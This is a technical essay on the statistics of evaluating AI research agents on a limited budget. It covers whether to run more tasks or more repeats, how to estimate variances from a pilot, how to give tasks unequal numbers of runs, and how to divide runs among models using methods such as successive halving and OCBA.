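Costs already paid should not affect the choice between more tasks and more repeats. In the running case as first described, the 30 tasks are ready to use, so S is zero and the evaluator should run each one once before repeating any. After that, as Mustahsan and colleagues note, more repeats are the only way to reduce the error further with the existing tasks.

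With all 30 tasks, the standard error for a wider claim is 0.058 with one run per model, 0.045 with two, 0.039 with three and 0.033 with six. More repeats can't bring it below 0.026, the part that comes from the task-by-model variance. Going from one run to three therefore achieves more than half of the reduction possible from repeats.

R* also marks the point where building new tasks becomes better than repeating old ones. Suppose the evaluator has finished the 30 × 3 design and receives another 120 GPU-days. A fourth repeat on every task would lower the standard error to 0.0365. Building four new tasks at 16 GPU-days each and running each three times would lower it to 0.0370, so the fourth repeat is slightly better. Beyond four repeats, new tasks are the better use of the budget. If the evaluator can't build new tasks and the error is still too large, they can limit the claim to the 30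 existing tasks, where more runs keep reducing the error toward zero.

### How much repeats helped on a coding benchmark

In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured both variances on 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site. They ran 16 models from five providers on each problem five times under each of two prompts, for a total of 15,840 runs. The site's own judge accepted or rejected each program. The summary figures here are for the more detailed prompt and exclude two models whose settings were not comparable with the rest.

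Repeats can remove only the run variance, so even an unlimited number can reduce the variance of a score by a factor of at most 1 + run variance / task variance. Zhou and colleagues call this the variance ceiling. Across models, its median was 1.34 and it ranged from 1.05 to 1.71. Unlimited repeats would narrow the confidence interval by at most 14% for the median model and 23% for the model with the highest ceiling. Repeats had so little effect because the models were mostly consistent, on average passing all five runs or failing all five on about 80% of the problems. The ceilings were similar under the shorter prompt, with a median of 1.29.

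They also tested the common method of calculating intervals by pooling a model's 495 runs as if each were a separate problem. The pooled intervals were wrong for both kinds of claim. For claims about new problems, they were too narrow by a median factor of 2.05, because five runs on one problem provide little more information about other problems than one run does. For claims about the same 99 problems, they were too wide by a factor of 1.96, because pooling treats lasting differences in difficulty between problems as random variation. For GPT-4.1, the pooled interval was 8.6 percentage points wide, compared with 18.2 for new problems and 4.1 for the fixed set. With the correct intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in the ranking were too close to separate.

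The intraclass-correlation study has the same mistake in one of its recommended formulas. For GPT-4o on the easiest GAIA questions, pooling 64 runs on each of 53 questions would give a margin of about 1.4 points. The paper's results table lists 8.7 points, which matches the spread across questions.

Another common practice is to report the standard error of the total score over three passes, as *MARS* (2026), a study of an automated AI research agent, does for MLE-bench. These error bars include only run variance, so they suit claims about a fixed set of tasks. Several are 0.0 because the percentage was the same in all three passes, but that is a coincidence of the small sample and does not mean the agent always performs the same way.

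Zhou and colleagues also calculated R* for their benchmark. Repeats become worthwhile once adding a new problem uses more of the budget than about 3.5 runs, and five repeats are optimal when it uses as much as about 88 runs. They conclude that the main reason to repeat runs is to estimate the run variance, and that two or three runs per problem are usually enough for this.

The 14% figure does not apply directly to research agents. The models wrote each program in a single response, at a low sampling temperature (a setting that controls how random a model's output is). An agent that makes hundreds of decisions over many hours has more opportunities for its runs to diverge. Most problems were also either easy or impossible for a given model, and Zhou and colleagues expect a higher ceiling on a benchmark with more problems of middling difficulty. Finally, the figure is for one model's score,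 where most of the variance comes from differences in task difficulty.

### Repeats help more in comparisons

When two models are compared on the same tasks, the difficulty they share cancels, so run variance makes up a larger share of the remaining variance. In the running example, unlimited repeats would reduce the variance of one model's score by a factor of about 1.5, narrowing its interval by at most 18%. For the difference between two models' scores, they would reduce the variance by a factor of 5, and the interval could narrow by up to 55%.

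Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found the same pattern in real data from more than 100,000 pairs of models, with run variance exceeding task variance in most comparisons. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the task part of the standard error was typically less than half the run part. The run variance was therefore typically more than 4 times the task variance, compared with exactly 4 times in the running example.

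The difference was greater for two versions of one model trained from the same starting point. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, the task part of their standard error was about a sixth of the run part. Wang calculated that averaging 36 answers per task would reduce the total standard error by about three quarters. In the actual comparison, averaging the results of five successive training checkpoints raised the measured lead from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5.

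For the same number of runs, new tasks still reduce the error at least as much as repeats do, but their advantage is small when run variance dominates. Suppose an evaluator can run either 5N tasks once or N tasks five times. At the variance ratio Zhou and colleagues measured for single scores (0.28), the standard error is twice as large with N repeated tasks as with 5N new ones. It is 34% larger in the running case, and only 5% larger at the ratio of 36 from the SWE-bench example. An evaluator who is comparing two similar systems and has run out of tasks can therefore expect repeats to be useful.

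Wang's results come from tests with right or wrong answers, and the ratio of run variance to task variance could be quite different for a new set of research tasks. The ratio also depends on settings such as temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, run variance was the larger part of the total at a temperature of 0.8 and the smaller part at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same.

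### How many runs a small improvement needs

The standard error also determines how large a true lead the evaluation is likely to detect. In the running case, a measured lead must exceed the margin of 0.058 to support a fixed-set claim. If the true lead were exactly 0.058, the measured lead would fall short about half the time. Evaluators usually aim for an 80% chance of detecting a true lead (80% power), which requires the true lead to be about 2.8 standard errors. With 30 tasks and three repeats, that is a lead of 0.08 for a fixed-set claim and 0.11 for a wider one.

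*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much coding agents' scores vary between repeated runs. It tested three models in two scaffolds at two temperature settings, running each combination ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 runs. The standard deviation of the score over the full benchmark was 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points, depending on the configuration. Scores still varied at temperature zero, which in theory makes a model deterministic. Two runs of the same agent typically diverged within the first 1% of the text they produced, and a small difference in wording could change how the agent searched and eventually its result.

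Their formula for the number of passes per system is:

passes = 2 × (2.8 × standard deviation of a pass / lead to detect)²

With the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point lead takes about 9 passes per system, and detecting a 1-point lead takes 36, because halving the lead quadruples the number of passes needed. Detecting a 10-point lead takes only one pass.

Bjarnason and colleagues use "run" to mean a pass over the whole benchmark, so their "9 runs" on 500 tasks are 4,500 single-task runs per system. The standard deviation of scores between passes also depends on the number of tasks, so the figure of nine does not transfer to smaller benchmarks. On MLE-bench, which has 75 tasks, GPT-4o's reported standard error was 0.5 points after 36 runs per task, which implies a standard deviation of about 3 points per pass. At that level, detecting a 2-point lead would take about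 36 passes per system, or 2,700 GPU-days. Almost no evaluation with runs this long can therefore detect improvements of one or two points.

The power calculation also applies only to a fixed-set claim, because it includes only run variance. For a wider claim, the task-by-model variance adds uncertainty that repeats cannot reduce. If that variance were 0.02 on SWE-bench Verified, as in the running case, detecting a 2-point lead would take about 41 passes instead of 9, and no number of passes would be enough to detect a 1-point lead, even with 500 tasks. The true variance for those systems may be lower, especially if the models are similar.

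### When one run per task is the wrong choice

The formulas support a simple rule, which is to run every task once and spend any remaining budget on new tasks. This minimises the error under the following conditions:

- The claim is about a wider population of tasks and concerns an average score.
- More tasks are available, and preparing them costs little compared with running them.
- New tasks are as relevant, as independent and as well made as the existing ones.
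- A run costs about the same on a new task as on an old one.
- The evaluator does not need to know the run variance.

Large sets of exam questions often come close to meeting these conditions, but research tasks often do not. The benchmarks described earlier have between 5 and 75 tasks, so an evaluator with 180 runs and two models can use every task in most of them. New tasks also usually take substantial resources to prepare, and even a modest 16 GPU-days of set-up raised the best number of repeats to four in the running case.

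Adding tasks also helps less when the tasks aren't independent. Suppose an evaluator expands ten tasks to 30 by making three variants of each, with the same codebase but different datasets. If one model handles a particular codebase well, it will probably lead on all three variants. That part of the variance shrinks only as the number of codebases grows, and there are still ten. The variants may help only slightly more than repeats would, and they take more work to prepare. Tasks added in a hurry may also have faulty graders, which neither formula accounts for.

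Running each task once also gives no estimate of the variance between runs, which a claim about a fixed set of tasks needs. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 880 coding tasks and five planned runs of each. If all five runs of every task would end the same way, one run per task gives exactly the same score as the full plan. But the evaluator can't know this from single runs, so a valid interval has to stay wide. The paper's solution is to run every task once and repeat a random subset, so 1,100 runs cover all 880 tasks and repeat 220 of them. If few of the repeated tasks give different results the second time, the evaluator can justify a narrower interval.

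They tested this on recorded results from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. The method gave narrower intervals on average than choosing the same number of runs at random from the full plan for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 31%. It is less useful with very few tasks because it makes no assumptions about how the results vary. If an evaluator ran 30 pass-or-fail tasks once, repeated eight of them and found no disagreement, the simpler of their two intervals would still extend about 0.27 on either side of the score. Small research benchmarks therefore need more repeats or stronger assumptions.

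Run variance can also differ greatly between research tasks. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) reports three runs per task for language models trained as research agents. On an image classification task, one of these models produced a valid result in two of three runs, for a mean accuracy of 0.667 and a standard deviation of 0.577. On a task about a repeated game, the same model's average reward was 2.635, with a standard deviation of 0.002. An evaluator would learn a lot from repeating the image task and almost nothing from repeating the game. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), where agents try to improve a small language model, most standard deviations across three seeds were between 1 and 3 points, but the standard deviation of one agent's score on code was 6.9.

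In Wiedmann and colleagues' study of agents that operate scientific models, about 54% of the variance in scores among genuine attempts came from differences between repeats, and configurations with higher average scores varied less. Run variance estimated from an older, weaker system may therefore be too high for a newer one, which would lead the evaluator to plan more repeats than necessary.

An evaluator comparing two models on existing research tasks can reasonably start by covering every available task, then repeat each one two or three times. An evaluator who still has to build the tasks can calculate R* from rough costs, since a twofold error in them usually changes the standard error by only a few percent. One run per task is a good choice when there are more suitable tasks than runs and the claim extends beyond the tasks tested.

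## Using a pilot and giving tasks unequal numbers of runs

The calculations so far have treated the variances as known and given every task the same number of repeats. In practice, an evaluator has to estimate the variances, usually from a small first batch of runs called a pilot. The pilot may also show that some tasks are noisier or cheaper than others, and giving those tasks more runs can reduce the error considerably. However, a small pilot doesn't reliably show which tasks are noisy, and following it too closely can give a worse result than equal repeats.

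### What a pilot should measure

The evaluator needs to estimate run variance, between-task variance (or task-by-model variance if the aim is to compare two models), cost per run and failure rate. Estimating run variance requires at least two runs of the same system on the same task, and estimating between-task variance requires several tasks. The evaluator can get cost per run and failure rate from the logs of the same runs. If there is no reason to favour particular tasks in advance, a pilot can give each task the same number of runs, as *Bayesian Optimal Sample Design for Surveys with Heteroscedasticity* (2026) does for surveys.

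How to treat a failed run depends on the cause. If a machine crashes, the evaluator repeats the run, so each score takes more compute. When one run in five crashes near its end, each completed 2 GPU-day run takes 2.5 GPU-days on average. If the agent itself runs out of time without submitting anything, the failure is part of its performance, and dropping the run would overstate that performance. Scoring such runs as zero increases the run variance. For example, if an agent finishes 80% of its runs, and the finished runs average 0.6 with a variance of 0.02, counting the rest as zero raises the run variance to about 0.07.

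Some of the variance between runs can come from scoring. Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, repeatedly ran several methods that improve an agent's prompts, memory or scaffold, and tested each resulting agent up to 16 times. Retesting the same agent gave standard deviations of 1.0 to 4.5 percentage points, depending on the benchmark and set-up. The true quality of agents from separate runs of one method had a standard deviation of 0 to 12.3 points. If scoring is the larger source of variation in a pilot, scoring each output several times usually uses less of the budget than another two-day run.

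### Estimating the variances step by step

In this invented pilot, two models each attempt five tasks twice. A model's sample variance on a task is half the squared difference between its two scores.

| Task | A's runs | A's mean | A's variance | B's runs | B's mean | B's variance | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7, 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.2, 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.1, 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.08 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.02 | −0.2 |
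| 3 | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.2, 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.1, 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0 |

The calculation has three steps:

1. Average each model's variances over the tasks. Both add up to 0.20, so the estimated run variance is 0.20 / 5 = 0.04 for each model.
2. Find the variance of the leads. Their mean is 0.1 and their squared distances from it add up to 0.24, so the variance is 0.24 / 4 = 0.06.
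3. Subtract the part that comes from luck in individual runs. Each lead is the difference between two averages of two runs, so this part is (0.04 + 0.04) / 2 = 0.04. The estimated task-by-model variance is 0.06 − 0.04 = 0.02.

These are moment estimators because they set the observed variances equal to their expected values and solve for the unknowns. To estimate one model's task variance, the evaluator starts with the variance of that model's task means instead. For model A this is 0.045, and subtracting 0.04 / 2 leaves 0.025. The subtraction is easy to miss, and omitting it in the comparison would triple the estimated task-by-model variance and make new tasks look more valuable than they are.

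The results match the values assumed in the running case. This pilot would use 20 runs, or 40 of the 360 GPU-days.

### How uncertain the estimates are

A real pilot of this size would rarely come so close. If scores follow a normal distribution and both models have the same run variance, the 95% interval around the estimate of 0.04 is 0.020 to 0.123. With ten tasks instead of five, it would be 0.023 to 0.083.

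The task-by-model variance is harder to estimate. An estimate of 0.02 has a standard error of about 0.046 with five tasks and 0.031 with ten. The estimate can also be negative when the leads vary less than expected from chance alone. If the true value is 0.02, the probability of a negative estimate is about 37% with five tasks and 27% with ten.

Since a variance can't be negative, evaluators usually report a negative estimate as zero. A zero estimate means that the pilot was too small to detect the variation between tasks, and is only weak evidence that there is none. An evaluator who planned with a value of zero would conclude that new tasks are useless and that a fixed-set claim extends to all similar tasks with no added uncertainty. It is safer to try several plausible values, such as 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05, and choose a design that does reasonably well with all of them. The best number of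 repeats, R*, depends only on the square root of the variance ratio, so a rough value is often good enough.

Larger pilots are more dependable. Zhou and colleagues estimated variances from two runs on 50 of their coding problems and compared them with results on the other 49. The intraclass correlation was off by 0.10 to 0.11 on average, and with five runs it was still off by 0.08. Estimates from two runs were not negative in any of their 2,800 random splits. But they were estimating single scores, which have large task variance, and they had many more tasks than most research benchmarks do.

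Results from earlier models can make up for a small pilot. In the example, the pilot has 10 degrees of freedom for run variance, one for each pair of runs. Suppose an earlier model ran three times on ten tasks, which gives 20 degrees of freedom, and had a run variance of 0.05. The evaluator might give this result half weight, or 10 degrees of freedom, because the newer models may be more consistent. The combined estimate is then (10 × 0.04 + 10 × 0.05) / 20 = 0.045, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.026 to 0.094. A Bayesian prior similarly treats earlier knowledge as extra data, and it also rules out negative variances. But with five tasks, the estimate of task-by-model variance will depend heavily on the prior, so it is worth checking whether another reasonable prior would change the design.

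### Run-to-run variation in 18,000 agent runs

Wiedmann and colleagues tested 432 configurations on each of four tasks, which makes their study an unusually large source of repeated agent runs. They released 18,240 logged runs, including follow-up experiments. Among genuine attempts, which are runs that beat a trivial score by a set margin, differences between repeats of the same configuration accounted for about 54% of the variance in scores.

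The 46% in the 54 to 46 split is variation between configurations, not between tasks, so the split can't serve as the ratio of run variance to between-task variance when choosing the number of repeats. The analysis subtracted each task's average before pooling three of the tasks, which removed differences in difficulty. The 46% therefore combines how good a configuration is in general with how well it suits a particular task. The formula for comparing two models requires only the second part, and the formula for one model's score requires the difficulty differences that the analysis removed.

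The share due to repeats also depends on which configurations the study included. Some agents received a full recipe for the task and others only a description of it. If the agents had been more similar, repeats would have made up a larger share. Even with the same configurations, the share ranged from 50% to 93% across the four tasks.

The figures for individual tasks are more useful for planning. The typical standard deviation between repeats was 85% of the gap between a trivial score and the reference score when agents estimated galaxy distances from images, and 11% to 18% of it on the other three tasks. Average costs ranged from $0.11 to $0.42 per run, and the share of runs that submitted an answer ranged from 62% to 95%. Run variance can differ just as much within one benchmark. In Messing's safety data, it was 0.001 for questions about specialized advice and 0.033 for questions about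 sex crimes.

### Giving more runs to noisy and cheap tasks

When tasks differ this much, equal repeats are not the most efficient way to measure an average. Suppose each task has a weight w in the final score, a run standard deviation s, a cost per run c and a number of runs n. For a fixed-set claim, the variance of the score is the sum over all tasks of:

w² × s² / n

One more run on a task reduces its term by roughly w² × s² / n² and costs c. If a GPU-day reduced the variance more on one task than on another, the evaluator could improve the design by moving runs to the first task. In the best design, w² × s² / (n² × c) is therefore the same for every task. Solving for n gives:

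n is proportional to w × s / √c

Neyman allocation, adjusted for cost, gives twice as many runs to a task with twice the standard deviation and half as many to a task whose runs each cost four times as much.

In the running example, one model's half of the budget is 180 GPU-days. Suppose 15 of the 30 tasks take 1 GPU-day per run and the other 15 take 3. Running every task once then takes 60 GPU-days, so the budget covers three repeats of each task. The average run variance is 0.04 in every row below, so equal repeats always give a standard error of 0.021.

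| Run variance, cheap tasks | Run variance, expensive tasks | Runs per cheap task | Runs per expensive task | Fall in variance against equal repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 2.1 | 3.3 | 3% |
| 0.04 | 0.04 | 4.4 | 2.5 | 7% |
| 0.07 | 0.01 | 7.3 | 1.6 | 40% |

For the last row, the cheap tasks have s / √c = √0.07 / 1 = 0.265 and the expensive ones have √0.01 / √3 = 0.058, so the cheap tasks get about 4.6 times as many runs. The gain is large because the runs that reduce the error most are also the cheapest. If the expensive tasks are the noisy ones, their higher cost offsets most of the benefit of running them more often, and equal repeats are nearly optimal. This less favourable case may be common, because runs have more opportunity to diverge on longer tasks. Wiedmann and colleagues' data showed no clear pattern, since the most expensive task was among the more consistent ones.

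If runs must be whole numbers, giving each low-compute task six runs and each high-compute task two uses exactly 180 GPU-days and still reduces the variance by 38%, which lowers the standard error from 0.021 to 0.017.

Unequal repeats help less with claims that extend beyond the tested tasks, because they don't reduce the between-task variance. If both models have noisy cheap tasks, the 6-and-2 design lowers the standard error of one model's lead over the other from 0.039 to 0.035. For a single model's score, with a task variance of 0.083, the standard error falls only from 0.057 to 0.055. The design is also meant specifically for measuring an average. When *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) monitored results continuously to identify the better of two systems, Neyman allocation saved almost nothing over equal sampling.

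### When the pilot misjudges the noise

The formula uses each task's true standard deviation across runs, which the evaluator doesn't know. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, describes a common solution. The evaluator first runs every task the same number of times, then estimates each task's standard deviation and divides the remaining runs in proportion to the estimates.

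This can fail badly when the pilot has few runs. In the invented pilot above, each model happened to get the same score twice on task 3, so the task's estimated run variance is zero and the task would get no further runs. Such coincidences are common on pass-or-fail tasks. Two runs agree half the time even when a system passes half the time, which is the pass rate at which its results vary most.

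Suppose an evaluator has 60 runs for ten such tasks, and the system passes each with probability 0.5. All the tasks are equally noisy, so six runs each would be best. After two pilot runs per task, both runs will have given the same result on about five tasks. If the evaluator gives all 40 remaining runs to the other five, the standard error of the average is 0.116, compared with 0.065 for six runs each. The tasks with only two runs cause most of the error, because each has a recorded average of 0 or 1 although its true average is 0.5.

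One remedy is to add a small amount of artificial data. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), a study of how to divide human checks of model outputs, adds half a success and half a failure to each group's pilot results. In the example, this would give about five runs to each task whose pilot runs agreed and seven to each of the others. For scores between 0 and 1, averaging each task's variance with the average variance across tasks has a similar effect.

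Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*, measured how much adaptive allocation helps. They sampled 1,024 answers to each question from six models and used these to simulate smaller evaluations on 107 model-benchmark pairs. If the evaluator knew the true variances, the best allocation would reduce the variance of a score by about 60%. Using the pilot variances directly reduced it by only 5.7% to 8.5%, even with the pilot size tuned on the same data. Their own method treats the success rates of all tasks as draws from one shared distribution, estimated from the whole pilot, so a task whose pilot runs all succeed or all fail still has a positive estimated variance. This method reduced the variance of the score by 12.8% with 8 runs per task and by 33.6% with 64, and in the worst case increased it by 2.4%.

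Evaluations of research agents rarely have 8 runs per task. If there are only three, using two for the pilot and one for a new run on every task leaves nothing to reallocate. The method also has to wait for the last pilot run before it can finish allocating the rest, which made evaluations take 11% to 34% longer in Shen and colleagues' tests. They reduced the delay by starting runs early if they were likely to be needed and discarding the ones that weren't, but when a run takes GPU-days, discarding it wastes a lot of compute.

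For small benchmarks, it is more practical to estimate one run variance for each of two or three groups of tasks, such as low-compute and high-compute tasks. In the running example, two pilot runs of all 30 tasks use 120 of the model's 180 GPU-days. The remaining 60 are enough for either a third run of every task or four more runs of each low-compute task. If tasks within a group are similarly noisy, the second option is better whenever the low-compute group has the higher run variance. The pilot gives 15 pairs of runs in each group, so the estimated ratio of the two variances would be within a factor of 2.9 of the true ratio 95% of the time if scores are normally distributed. If the true ratio is 7, the evaluator would almost certainly choose the better option.

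If the groups have similar standard deviations, unequal repeats help little and can do worse than equal repeats. *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots* (Cai and Rafi, 2022) studied experiments that compare a treatment group with a control group. With a pilot of 20 people and normally distributed outcomes, Neyman allocation did worse than an equal split whenever the ratio of the standard deviations was between 0.70 and 1.43. The loss was at most about 3% for normal outcomes, but it reached 17% to 26% for outcomes with occasional extreme values. Research tasks on which most runs fail and a few score very high could have the same problem.

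Cai and Rafi's preferred remedy is to raise the estimated ratio of standard deviations to a power between 0 and 1, which moves the design towards equal repeats. In the running case the true ratio is 2.6, and a power of 0.5 would reduce it to 1.6. *Benefits and Costs of Adaptive Sampling* (2026) also finds that Neyman allocation beats equal sampling whenever the variances differ, if the pilot is large enough. With runs this expensive, however, such a pilot could use up most of the budget.

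### When pilot runs can count towards the result

If the evaluator fixed the number of runs per task before the pilot, the pilot is the first part of the evaluation and all of its runs count. Those runs should have used the same system, task and grader as the later runs. If the evaluator repaired a grader after the pilot, the pilot outputs need regrading. If the scaffold changed, the pilot runs belong to a different system.

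Reusing pilot runs is harder when their scores decided how many more runs each task would get. Suppose a system passes a task 20% of the time. The evaluator runs it twice, stops if the results agree, and otherwise runs it eight more times. The most likely result is two failures, after which testing stops and the task scores zero. Averaging all the runs would therefore give an expected score of about 12% instead of 20%. For a system that passes 80% of the time, the same rule would give about 88%.

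Shen and colleagues avoid this bias by calculating one average from the pilot and another from the later runs, then combining them with weights chosen before the pilot. With 8 runs per task, for example, they use 4 for the pilot and give its average a weight of 0.48. This method needs at least one new run of every task, but the 6-and-2 design gives the expensive tasks none after the pilot. The bias in that design should be small, since the number of runs depends on the noise of a whole group and not on chance results on a single task. An evaluator who wants to avoid the bias entirely could use an earlier model's results to choose the design.

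Pooling pilot and later data can also make the confidence interval too narrow. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, used pilots to decide which answers from 19 question-answering systems people should check. Cautiously adjusting the selection based on the pilot made the estimates more accurate for 17 of the systems than using automatic scores alone, but the usual 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. On human preference data, the same adjustment improved the estimates in only one of eight set-ups.

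### Keeping the intended task weights

Unequal repeats should not change how much each task counts. If every task is meant to count equally, the evaluator averages the runs within each task first and then averages across tasks, as Cheng and colleagues do. Averaging all runs together gives more weight to tasks with more runs.

In the 6-and-2 design, the 15 cheap tasks provide 90 of the 120 runs. Suppose model A truly averages 0.7 on the cheap tasks and 0.4 on the expensive ones. Its correct score is 0.55, but its average over all runs would be 0.625. If model B averages 0.6 on both groups, it is better than A by 0.05, but averaging over all runs would rank it below A. More runs in the same proportions would only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong ranking.

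Some benchmarks give tasks different weights. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (Tam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on ten MLE-bench competitions and counted the four of medium complexity twice as much as the six of low complexity. These weights are the w in the allocation formula, so a medium-complexity competition should get twice as many runs as a low-complexity one if their noise and cost are equal. The final score still uses the original weights, however many runs each competition received.

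## Dividing runs among models

How to divide runs among models depends on what the evaluator wants to learn. An evaluator checking whether five new models beat an existing one needs an accurate comparison of each with that baseline. A company choosing a model to deploy only needs to identify the best of the six, while a leaderboard has to rank them all. These aims lead to quite different designs for the 180 runs in the running case.

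### Comparing new models with one baseline

When an evaluator compares k new models with the same baseline, every baseline run counts in all k comparisons. If the baseline has n₀ runs and each new model has n, luck in individual runs adds this much variance to each measured lead:

run variance × (1/n₀ + 1/n)

One more baseline run lowers all k of these variances, each by about run variance / n₀². One more run of a new model lowers only one of them, by about run variance / n². The best division makes the two gains equal, so k / n₀² = 1 / n², which gives:

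n₀ = √k × n

*Adding a treatment arm to an ongoing clinical trial*, a review of trial methods, credits the statistician Charles Dunnett with the rule that the baseline should get √k times as many runs as each of k new models. With five new models and 180 runs, the baseline gets about 56 runs and each new model about 25. The variance of each new model's estimated lead over the baseline is then 0.0023, about 13% lower than the 0.0027 from an equal split of 30 runs per model. The reduction would be only 3% with two new models and 21% with ten.

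Extra baseline runs also make the comparisons less dependent on each other. If the baseline scores high by chance, all five new models look worse. The correlation between the errors in any two new models' leads over the baseline is 0.50 with equal division and 0.31 with the √k rule.

The rule is harder to apply when every model should attempt the same tasks. √5 is about 2.2, so the evaluator could approximate the rule by running each new model once and the baseline twice on 25 of the 30 tasks, for 175 runs. For a claim about only those 25 tasks, the variance is 10% lower than with equal division. For a claim that extends to other tasks, it is only 4% lower, because the design covers five fewer tasks. Equal division over all 30 tasks is simpler and almost as good here.

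The rule assumes that all models are equally noisy and cost the same to run. If they differ in noise or cost, the evaluator adjusts the ratio as Neyman allocation does for tasks. The clinical-trial review also reports that unequal allocation generally has little benefit when a trial can drop treatments partway through.

### Finding the best model by successive halving

Finding the best of several options from noisy samples is called best-arm identification. The name comes from a comparison to slot machines, in which each option is a machine's arm and each sample is a pull.

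The simplest method is to run every model equally often and choose the highest average. *Review on Ranking and Selection* (2020) gives a formula from Robert Bechhofer's 1954 work for the number of runs this takes:

runs per model = 2 × h² × run variance / lead²

The constant h depends on the number of models and the required probability of choosing correctly. For six models and a 95% probability, h is about 2.23. If the best model leads every other model by 0.1 on a fixed set of tasks, the evaluator needs 40 runs per model, or 240 in total. An evaluator with only 180 runs has reason to look for a method that gives fewer runs to weak models.

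Successive halving is one such method. *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2015) credits it to Karnin and colleagues (2013). The evaluator splits the budget equally between rounds, divides each round's runs equally among the remaining models, and drops the worse half after each round. Six models take three rounds of 60 runs, which happen to fit the 30 tasks well:

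| Round | Models | New runs per model | Tasks | Total runs per remaining model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 10 | 10 tasks, once each | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 20 | The other 20 tasks, once each | 30 |
| 3 | 2 | 30 | All 30 tasks, a second time | 60 |

The two finalists end with 60 runs each instead of 30. Suppose two models are much better than the other four and differ from each other by 0.05. Allowing for variation between tasks, the chance of choosing the better of the two is about 81% with equal division and 87% with halving. The winner's measured score tends to be too high, since luck helps decide which model wins.

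Halving can eliminate the best model after one unlucky batch. After ten tasks, the standard error of the difference between two models' scores is 0.10. If the best model's true score is 0.1 higher than those of all five others, it will finish in the bottom half of the first round about 11% of the time, assuming normally distributed errors. Halving would then find the best model at most 89% of the time, compared with 86% for equal division. Halving helps most when several models are clearly worse than the rest, and helps little when all the others are close behind the leader.

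A longer first round makes this mistake less likely. If all six models attempt 15 tasks, the chance of eliminating the best one falls to about 6%. The three remaining models can then split the other 90 runs, for a total of 45 each. This design also takes two rounds instead of three.

Halving is close to optimal when all options are equally noisy, according to *Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification with Heterogeneous Reward Variances* (2023), which also extends it to options with unequal noise. *Learning with a Budget* (2026) limits the resources spent instead of the number of samples, which suits models with very different fees. *Rate-optimal Design for Anytime Best Arm Identification* (Komiyama, Jang and Honda, 2025) offers a method that doesn't require knowing the total budget in advance.

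### Giving more runs to close rivals

Halving uses only the order of the models, while optimal computing budget allocation (OCBA) also uses the gaps between their scores. OCBA comes from simulation research, where engineers compare designs for systems such as supply chains by running noisy simulations of them. *Review on Ranking and Selection* traces OCBA to papers by Chen in 1996 and Chen and colleagues in 2000.

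For every model except the leader, OCBA sets the number of runs in proportion to:

(run standard deviation / distance behind the leader)²

A model half as far behind gets four times as many runs, because a small gap takes more evidence to confirm. The leader's share is:

leader's standard deviation × √(sum over the other models of (runs / standard deviation)²)

If all models are equally noisy and k rivals are equally far behind, this gives the leader √k times as many runs as each rival. This matches the baseline rule because the leader is part of every comparison that matters.

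Suppose six models have equally noisy scores, and five of them trail the leader by 0.05, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2. Of 180 runs, the leader should get 71, the closest rival 67, the next two 17 each and the last two 4 each, so almost four-fifths of the budget goes to the top two.

The evaluator doesn't know the true distances or variances, so the procedure in *Review on Ranking and Selection* starts with at least five runs of each model and calculates the shares from the results. It then runs another batch to bring each model closer to its share, and repeats this until the budget is spent.

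An unlucky start can cause the same problem here as in halving. In the example, a model that seems to trail the leader by 0.2 after ten runs has already had more than its share of the runs, which is four, so it gets no more unless the estimates change. If the standard error of the difference is 0.10, a model as good as the leader would seem to trail by at least 0.2 about 2% of the time.

Wu and Zhou (2018), in *Analyzing and Provably Improving Fixed Budget Ranking and Selection Algorithms*, proved that for large budgets, the probability of choosing the wrong option falls exponentially if the first round grows in proportion to the total budget, but only as a power of the budget if the first round has a fixed size. The proof doesn't establish the best share for 180 runs, but it is a good reason to make the first round a substantial part of the budget instead of only five runs per model.

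*Fundamental Limitations of Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification* (Goldberger, 2026) shows that, with three or more options, no method that adjusts the division of samples as results come in can match, on every problem, the ideal fixed division chosen by someone who already knows the true averages. For six options, the bound implies that every such method has some problem on which it needs about 1.5 times as many samples as the ideal to reach the same small error probability. An evaluator can therefore reasonably choose a simple method instead of searching for one that is always best.

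### Weighting models by rank

Some evaluators want a good ranking of all the models but care most about the top ones. Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, studied this problem for machine translation, where people score the outputs and each score costs money.

Given a set of models, a set of test items and a budget, the aim is to score only some of the model-item pairs and still get the ranking that scoring all of them would give. At each step, a rule uses the scores so far to choose a model, which is then scored on the next item in a fixed order.

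The measure of success is a weighted version of Kendall's tau, which compares the resulting ranking with the full one. It adds the weights of all pairs of models in the right order, subtracts the weights of those in the wrong order, and divides the result by the total weight, so a perfect ranking scores 1. In the main experiments, a model's weight is 1/rank², and a pair's weight is the product of its two models' weights, so mistakes near the top count most.

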